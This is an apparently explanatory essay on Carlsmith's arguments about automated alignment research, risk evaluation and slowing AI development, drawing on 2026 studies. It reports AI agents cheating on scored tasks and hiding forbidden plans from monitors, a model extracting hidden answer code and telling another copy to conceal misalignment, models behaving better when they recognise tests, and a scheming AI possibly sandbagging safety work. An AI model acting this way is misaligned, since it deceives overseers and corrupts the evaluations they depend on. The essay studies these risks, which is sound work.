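Carlsmith thinks the most important use of AI labour is alignment research. The fifth essay in the series is about AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in that research at least as well as top human experts. Following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, he calls such an automated alignment researcher an "alignment MVP", where MVP stands for "minimum viable product". Humans may still supervise it, so building one doesn't mean handing the problem over to AI.

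He compares a path through this milestone with a "humans-only path", on which people work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without such help. His argument that the first is open whenever the second is runs as follows:

1. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research better than any human, so it would count as an automated alignment researcher.
2. Weaker systems would plausibly count as well, and they are no harder to make safe.
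3. Humans who could build an aligned superintelligence could therefore also build an automated alignment researcher.
4. That researcher would safely produce work at least as good as theirs, and faster, so humans who could have finished the job alone could also finish it with help.

The claim about superintelligence is true almost by definition, but it proves little, because if nothing short of superintelligence qualified, the path through an automated researcher would be the same as the humans-only path. The argument therefore depends on the claim about weaker systems, which Carlsmith openly assumes. It is plausible, because a weaker system has fewer ways to do damage and people can check more of its work. Carlsmith doubts that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting safe research of top human quality in the first place, since he expects superintelligence to bring many problems of its own.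 Even if he is wrong about this, the path is still available, though it saves less effort.

The claim that AI help can only improve the odds is the weakest, because it assumes that the help is safe. An automated alignment researcher is safe by definition, but a real developer has only a system that it *believes* to be one. Suppose that humans working alone would certainly succeed given thirty years, and that a developer who builds an apparent automated researcher has a one-in-five chance of having built a subtly bad one without noticing. With thirty years available, relying on that system would lower the chance of success from 100% to 80%. With only five years, humans working alone would certainly fail, so relying on the system would raise the chance of success from zero to 80%.

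So the logical argument is sound but modest, and Carlsmith's practical case depends on speed. He says it is worth first building an AI to do a job when three conditions hold: the job is hard to do alone, the AI would help a lot, and building the AI is much easier than the job. Alignment plausibly meets all three conditions, unlike folding laundry. He also thinks building an automated researcher might succeed where humans alone would fail altogether, but this makes most sense if the researcher is somewhat better than top humans, not merely faster.

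### Research that nobody can check

Developers can train an AI to do a task well, or correct it by trial and error, only if they can tell good work from bad. Otherwise the AI may learn to write research that flatters its reviewers' opinions or to cheat on whatever test they set, or the reviewers may be unable to judge its results. Reviewers face some of these problems with human colleagues too, but they usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying, and less evidence that an AI is.

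Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research aims only to improve a score, such as the error rate on a prediction task. Normal science has no single score, but researchers can run further experiments and check the mathematics. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or a new account of what could go wrong with superintelligence, has no score and can't be checked in these ways, so people judge it by thinking and arguing, and their disagreements often last for decades.

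Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental part of alignment research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test ways of checking harder work, such as splitting a judgement into smaller ones, staging debates between AI systems, or looking inside a model to see how it reached its answer. With better checks, people could begin to trust AI with conceptual research. The plan becomes circular if building the first automated researcher takes more conceptual work than humans can do unaided. He is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't.

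Carlsmith also notes that poor evaluation slows the capability loop, and that companies which want AI to cure cancer will have to solve much the same problem. These points are only partly reassuring, because capability research has more scores to measure progress by, and the automation of science in general may come too late to help in a fast race.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, can be used to estimate how much human checking limits the speedup from AI. Under this law, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does everything except human checking ten times as fast, a project that was 10% checking finishes about 5.3 times as fast, while one that was 50% checking finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If safety research needs more human checking than capability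 research, AI labour will widen the gap between them even if it is equally good at both.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) take the objection further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Setting aside sabotage and cases in which researchers know they have found no solution, they worry about research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice. They argue that many alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so the errors will be systematic and won't cancel out. A developer misled by such research would build the next system in the false belief that it is safe.

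Carlsmith's reply partly answers this objection, because experiments catch many mistakes. But somebody still has to judge what the experiments show together before building a stronger system, and Carlsmith calls that judgement at least partly conceptual. The objection applies most strongly to that judgement, and automating the experiments doesn't remove it.

### Sabotage and dangerous abilities

A scheming AI would have a motive to deliberately do bad safety research, or to hold back its best ideas, while doing capability research well. Carlsmith considered it quite unlikely in 2025 that existing models were scheming, and thought that the first AI able to automate safety research might be similar enough to them not to scheme either. He also doubts that alignment research requires AI with long-term goals of its own, since a field can pursue a long-term aim even if each contributor works only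 on short tasks.

Some pessimists think any AI that could do science as well as the best humans would scheme. In one version of this view, serious research means repeatedly asking what one is really trying to achieve, and an AI that asks this will discover that it doesn't want what humans want. Carlsmith doesn't try to refute the view in detail, but he notes that it makes strong predictions about how much science people will get from AI that isn't scheming. Each advance in research by AI without signs of scheming is therefore some evidence against it.

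If the available AI does scheme, Carlsmith's first recommendation is to look for another plan. As a fallback, people could still use it for work they can check thoroughly, if they also block its other options and can get its best efforts. They should do this only until they can build AI that doesn't scheme. He says the good record of normal science is less reassuring here, because scientists have rarely had to deal with colleagues trying to mislead the whole field. Experiments would have made it harder for a team of Einsteins to persuade other physicists of a false theory if those physicists had been on the lookout, but Carlsmith leaves open whether the team could have succeeded.

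An AI might also be dangerous by the time it is useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI working on alignment has to understand human psychology, game theory and computer security, exactly the subjects one would want to keep from a hostile system. Carlsmith replies that AI systems trained on ordinary internet text have already been trained on material about all three, so the extra risk seems worth taking. He adds that an automated researcher needs only to match top human experts, far short of superintelligence. This is less reassuring about many thousands of fast copies than about a single system, and the benefits Carlsmith hopes for depend on running a great many copies.

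### Late arrival, scarce resources and the case for humans first

Carlsmith finds the practical objections more compelling than the idea that alignment research is too hard to automate in principle, but he has less to say in reply to them. The skills needed for safety work may arrive well after those needed for capability research. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on, and someone has to do the tedious work of adapting AI to its tasks. Even a perfect automated researcher is of little use if its developer gives it too little computing power or only two weeks to finish. He answers that people have to do the work, fund it and make time for it, and that making time requires capability restraint. He also worries that talk of AI solving alignment could serve as cover for reckless development or make people complacent.

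Connor Leahy and co-authors objected in 2024 that alignment has to come before anyone can safely use AI for such work. They argued that in plans of this kind alignment "gets implicitly solved" along the way, without any explanation of how. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at least as of early 2024, went further and held that people at their present level of ability should not attempt the technical problem at all. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a long global pause.

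Carlsmith places a heavy burden of proof on strategies that depend only on restraint or human labour. Restraint on that scale is hard to achieve, and forgoing AI labour now would mean giving up "the most powerful tool in the toolbox", which he admits is also the most dangerous. He agrees with his critics that people need some success with alignment before they can trust AI with the rest. Part of their disagreement is over how much, and he expects to need much less than they do. The amount needed depends on how well people can check AI's work at each stage, which researchers can test.

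### What AI did for safety research in 2026

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested AI on safety research whose results can be scored. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared their results. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and an evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

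On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't score well by neglecting one. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

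For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

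The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from failure, and their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it because the scores are noisy. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would look about 5 points better than it was. The experiment shows that AI can search through fixes faster and more cheaply than people, at about $4 an hour for an agent against $150 for a researcher, but not that AI has better ideas.

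A smaller test comes closer to the safety loop. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet been through most of its alignment training. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The weaker model's data thus produced much of the measured improvement in the stronger model's behaviour. However, the agents optimised for the same audit that was used to score the model, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive heavy further training.

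Monitors detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the result provides little evidence about a determined saboteur.

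Success on small models doesn't always carry over to larger ones. In April 2026, Claude agents worked on an unsolved safety problem that involved a weak model and a strong one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two humans recovered 23% in about a week, according to Winsome Marketing, an agency blog summarising Anthropic's own account. The findings did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

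AI did much worse when nobody supplied a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which bears on alignment, and the other was about detecting changes in the data fed to a model. The agents, again running on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit and further credit for experiments.

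The agents handled all the engineering, which nine of eleven surveyed collaborators had expected them to fail at. They read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped promising ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and carried on. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

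Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But a repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The subagent that reviewed the agents' drafts never accepted one, although an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early versions. The subagent's verdicts might mean that AI can recognise bad research before it can produce good research, or equally that the subagent rejects everything.

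The two studies fit Carlsmith's ordering, but they also show how much of his plan was still missing. He wants to begin by automating experimental research at the level of top humans, which includes choosing the questions and knowing when to start again. By mid-2026, AI could do the scored part of that work and most of the engineering. These abilities help the safety loop only where somebody has already built a test for a danger. The capability loop has more ready-made scores, although it also needs judgement that AI lacked. Both studies relied mainly on Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

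Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how much the company used AI in its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. To "lead" means to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26% figure is Anthropic's own, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks.

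The 26% is a share of the work, so we can't tell from it how much faster anything went, or whether safety gained as much as capability. Anthropic's figures for computing power are slightly more informative. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Safety research at Anthropic could therefore at least use AI labour, but other AI-driven research received about seven times as much computing power as AI-driven safety research. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports the company's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power, so the real imbalance in effort may be smaller.

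A stronger measurement of the capability loop came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's figure for AI's share as about 80%. It also reports METR's warning that the estimate relies on Anthropic's own index, which measures tasks that are easy to verify and might overstate the real improvement.

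Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

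AI made Alder's capability research twice as fast, which is close to METR's estimate for a real company. Nobody has published a matching figure for safety research, so it is unclear which row of Alder's table Anthropic is in. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had warned in March that existing data might not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and they proposed new metrics to find out. An index of safety progress would be harder to build than the kind of capability index METR used. It could add up scores on known failures, as Chen and colleagues did, but a developer's safety range also depends on failures that nobody has written a test for yet.

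## Risk evaluation and when it changes a decision

Testing an AI system doesn't change its developer's capability frontier or safety range, so risk evaluation helps only if it leads somebody to make a better decision. Carlsmith acknowledges that his series covers risk evaluation in less depth than safety progress, and his third essay includes little about it beyond a definition and a list of examples.

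### Three jobs

Under this definition, risk evaluation includes locating the capability frontier, locating the safety range, and forecasting where the next step would put them. These tasks call for different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Job it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests, such as timed software tasks | Locating the capability frontier | Whether the system would misuse its abilities |
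| Tests of motivation, such as traps that tempt a model to cheat | Locating the safety range | How the system behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Forecasts, such as trend lines | Predicting the effect of the next step | Whether the trend will hold |
| Safety cases | Judging whether a particular system lies within the safety range | Whatever the evidence behind them leaves open |

A new model can pose more risk than its predecessors without advancing its developer's capability frontier. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic concludes that the model does not advance the company's frontier, because its Opus and Mythos models are more capable. Anthropic still rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

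A risk forecast for future models applies only under certain conditions. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create danger through automated AI research or through models that copy themselves and survive outside human control. When OpenAI produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR checked whether the forecast still applied. It found that the model's abilities were on trend and that there were no risk-critical changes in its affordances, architecture or training incentives. If the model had been trained in a new way, METR would have needed to make a new forecast.

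OpenAI used a forecast to decide what to assume about new models before it had test results. It announced that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High.

A safety case brings the other evidence together. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model posed no significant risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low but not negligible". The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Anthropic also cites Opus 4.6's continuity with earlier models as evidence against the kind of deception that would undermine its tests, so any mistake the company made about the earlier models would carry over.

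### Why the safety range is the hardest to locate

One success is enough to prove that a model has an ability, such as breaking out of a secure browser. Failure proves less, because the testers may have given poor instructions or the model may have held back, but the testers can try again.

Calling a system safe is a claim about everything it will do, including in situations nobody has thought of. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, then by a standard statistical rule, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence level, 300 clean tests rule out failure rates above roughly 1%, but ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million clean tests. These limits apply to real use only if the tests resemble it.

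A developer also has to infer where the limit lies from systems on the safe side of it. If the developer instead built stronger and stronger systems until one failed, that failure might be the loss of control it wanted to avoid.

For now, developers and evaluators can use capability tests to assess safety, because a system too weak to cause a catastrophe is within the safety range whatever its motives. METR (2026) concentrated on capability for this reason when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and said it expected alignment to become increasingly important as capabilities improve. Beyond the upper end of the sweet spot, capability tests are no longer enough, and evaluators need evidence about what an AI would choose to do.

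### What a test is worth

In this illustration, Alder, the invented developer, thinks its next model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. Deploying an unsafe model does 100 units of harm, and holding a model back means a loss of 10 units whether or not it is safe. Without a test, Alder expects to lose 20 units if it deploys (20% of 100) and 10 if it holds back, so it should hold back.

Now Alder gets a test that catches 80% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If Alder follows the test, it holds back in 24% of cases, 16% because the test catches an unsafe model and 8% because it flags a safe one. Holding back in these cases adds 2.4 units to the expected loss. In another 4% of cases, Alder deploys an unsafe model that passed, which adds 4 units. The total expected loss is 6.4 units, 3.6 less than if Alder held back without the test.

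| What Alder does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Deploys regardless | 20 |
| Holds back regardless | 10 |
| Obeys a test that catches 80% of unsafe models | 6.4 |
| Obeys a test that catches 40% of unsafe models | 13.6 |

A cautious developer would do worse by acting on the weaker test than by holding back. Alder should deploy only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 10%, the point at which the expected harm from deploying equals the loss from holding back. A pass on the better test lowers the chance from 20% to about 5%. A pass on the weaker test lowers it only to about 14%, so Alder should hold back whatever the result, and the test has no value because it can't change the decision. With these numbers, a test has to catch more than 60% of unsafe models before Alder should deploy a model that passes.

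The better test is worth nothing too if Alder will deploy regardless. Its expected loss is then 20 with or without the test.

Loss of control would do far more harm than 100 units on this scale. If the harm is 10,000 and everything else stays the same, following a test's result is worthwhile only if the test catches more than 99.6% of unsafe models. Developers who face a possible catastrophe therefore need either extremely good tests or good reasons to think the model is safe before they test it.

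In the example, Alder can only deploy or hold back, but a real developer can also use the results to repair the model. This important benefit is where risk evaluation overlaps with safety progress. Even a test too weak to justify deployment might help researchers find something to fix.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

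The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. If a cheated task counted as a failure, which is METR's usual rule, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If METR discarded those attempts, it was 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If cheating counted as success, it was over 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

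The cheating spoiled the measurement of capability, but it was also evidence about the model's motivation. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because a company that detects and reports it would probably detect worse misbehaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had already reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A clean record from the next model could therefore mean either that it behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and METR thinks outsiders can't tell which without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

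Models can also behave well because they recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour. The training also made models more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made models behave better. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

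Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't a reliable way to measure its awareness of tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than its predecessor. Further analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this had not yet distorted the results much, but he expected later models to recognize tests more often and mention them less.

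If unsafe models can recognise a test, it can catch far fewer of them than its published accuracy suggests. Suppose Alder's test catches 80% of unsafe models that don't recognise it, but half of all unsafe models do recognise it and behave perfectly. The test then catches only 40% of unsafe models. Alder thinks its expected loss is 6.4, but it is actually 13.6, and holding back would have been better.

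Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves be dangerous, because testers have to give a model tools and something to attack. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported "increased uncertainty" after incidents involving models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. It also described the two models' cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model it had released. As models get better at hacking, evaluators need stronger containment to test them safely.

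### Decisions at a capability threshold

Developers usually turn evaluations into decisions by setting thresholds in advance and tying safeguards to them. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

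On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. The evidence was preliminary and only a few days old, but OpenAI tightened security, extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. This is a cautious way to use a threshold, because doubt alone triggers the safeguards and anyone who thinks the model is below the threshold has to prove it.

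OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen the answers during training. OpenAI therefore built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra discovered and used two unknown ones in the process. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

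The Critical rating is about the capability frontier, so OpenAI also needed evidence about safeguards and motivation to decide whether it could release Astra safely. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release, with more limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

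These results are encouraging, but it's hard to infer a level of risk from them. If an attacker had an 8.5% chance of success on each try and the tries were independent, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Astra's perfect score on the traps is also weaker evidence about situations very different from the Hugging Face attack.

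One of Anthropic's measurements has come close to a threshold. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point.

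In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess for October as about twice the speed of a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had crossed the threshold. He also notes that only six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

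Better data might not settle the matter. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about how to combine it. The choice of measure also matters a lot. The Indian Express reports that staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, far above any estimate of how much faster the models were improving.

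When an estimate's range includes the threshold, the decision depends on where the burden of proof lies. If Anthropic applied the standard OpenAI used for Astra, it would have to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out. If it waits for clear evidence, it might put the safeguards in place after the models that needed them. In November, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and promised a report on the company's compliance with its own policy, ETV Bharat reported.

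### Who evaluates and who acts

Developers do most of the evaluation and make most of the decisions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes this to their control of the data, logs and models that evaluators need. This control lets them largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays for it and what the public learns. Outside evaluations have usually supplemented developers' own tests rather than replaced them. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited outside teams to examine matters such as scheming, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone for long periods.

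AI developers usually set conditions when they invite outside evaluators. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's informal understanding was that they were checking for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

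Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model, but they can't stop its release. But since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from the providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a provider to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers centre on models that companies offer in the EU, so they are less suited to addressing the danger from systems that a developer uses only internally.

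Most findings by outside evaluators have had little visible effect. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response in which the company credited the finding. Governments took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

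The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing, since a company can fix a problem quietly or without saying who found it. An outsider still can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. The data also end in the month when the Commission's powers began, so they can't show whether those powers make a difference.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, so they can study internal systems that outsiders never see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, recommends that they first study how a developer monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. They say METR carried out the first embedded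 assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026.

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies backed the idea, and Sam Altman promised evaluators at OpenAI "employee-like access". More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make the results credible. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted frontier companies to have no ownership stake in the evaluators and no other significant business with them.

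OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, fell short of Altman's promise. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that could covertly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

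The assessors' access is narrower than an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

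More access would not be enough if evaluators lacked the time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

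Evaluators also need someone to act on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. For Alder, better access might raise the share of unsafe models that evaluators catch from 40% to 80%, but this doesn't help if Alder deploys the models regardless.

### Does evaluation lend cover to continued development?

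Some people worry that risk evaluation makes dangerous work look responsible. A company can publish test results, invite auditors and carry on as before. Governments and the public may then relax, although nobody has shown that the next system is safe.

Whether this happens depends on what people would have done without the evaluation. If Alder would have held back but now deploys when a model passes the weak test, its expected loss rises from 10 to 13.6. If it would have deployed anyway but now stops when the test flags a model, its expected loss falls from 20 to 13.6. Frontier developers mostly look like the second case, since they keep building and releasing stronger models unless they have a specific reason to stop. The objection is stronger when a government is deciding whether to intervene, because a regulator that would have stopped a risky project might let it continue if the developer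 passed a weak test.

Defenders of evaluation reply that voters, companies and governments won't accept the large sacrifices restraint requires without evidence of danger. Carlsmith lists "scary demos" among the ways to radically improve people's understanding of AI risk. METR's report on Anthropic had some of this effect. According to Boise State Public Radio, the report raised concern in the field about AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, which some people want new laws to restrict. Mowshowitz says the report persuaded many readers that such AI would arrive sooner, though he thinks they should have known already.

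The evidence only partly supports this reply. Altman made his promise about embedded evaluators after the Hugging Face attack, so a real incident moved OpenAI further than years of outside testing had. Relying on incidents to persuade people is a poor strategy for loss of control, because the incident that convinces everyone might be one they can't recover from. Evaluators can also find evidence of safety, as METR did when it agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. They have to publish such findings even when these weaken the case for restraint, or nobody will have reason to believe them when they report danger.

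Developers can reduce the problem of cover by announcing before a test which result would make them stop, and what they will do if the result is unclear. OpenAI came close to this in its response to Astra in August, since it had defined the Critical level in advance and acted before it was certain. Outsiders can compare a developer's decision with a rule it announced in advance, even if they can't repeat the test.

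## When slowing AI development is worth its cost

A developer that announces in advance which test result would make it stop must also be able to stop, and stopping must be worth what it costs. Carlsmith's basic argument for capability restraint has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Making the next generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the research.
2. In some realistic cases, development at full speed leaves too little time.
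3. In those cases, humans lose control unless somebody slows development down.
4. The ability to slow down is therefore valuable.

Someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction will reject the second premise. Carlsmith sets that objection aside, but asks such people what would change their minds about the danger and what they would then think of restraint.

The conclusion concerns the ability to slow down, so it doesn't imply that anyone should slow down today. Carlsmith calls acquiring this ability "building the brakes", and he finds the case for it especially strong. To see why, suppose there is a 20% chance that development at full speed ends in a loss of 100 units, and that slowing down would prevent this but lose 30 units itself. Slowing down regardless would lose 30 units to avoid an expected loss of 20. But a civilization with brakes, and with evidence that reliably identifies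 the bad case, would slow down only in that case. It would save 70 units when that happened, or 14 on average. If the evidence reveals only half of the bad cases, the brakes are worth 7 units on average, and without any evidence they are worth nothing.

The argument also requires that the benefits of being able to slow AI development outweigh the downsides, including the risk that someone will use the power to stop AI for other purposes.

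### Why a race need not be a prisoner's dilemma

Many people expect nobody to slow down, because AI development is a race. Carlsmith bases his game theory on Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. The essay reports a common version of this objection, which is that if people who worry about safety try to slow AI down, they will mostly slow it down in the United States, and developers elsewhere will go fast.

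In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect even though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may be less hopeless. In his example, a country believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

He puts no numbers on the outcomes that humanity survives, so these values are only illustrative. Each country values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, and one its rival leads at 0.4, so each considers itself the safer developer. The compromise that results if neither rushes is worth *v* to each. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

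| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country waits** | 0.9*v* | 0.16 |
| **Country rushes** | 0.50 | 0.33 |

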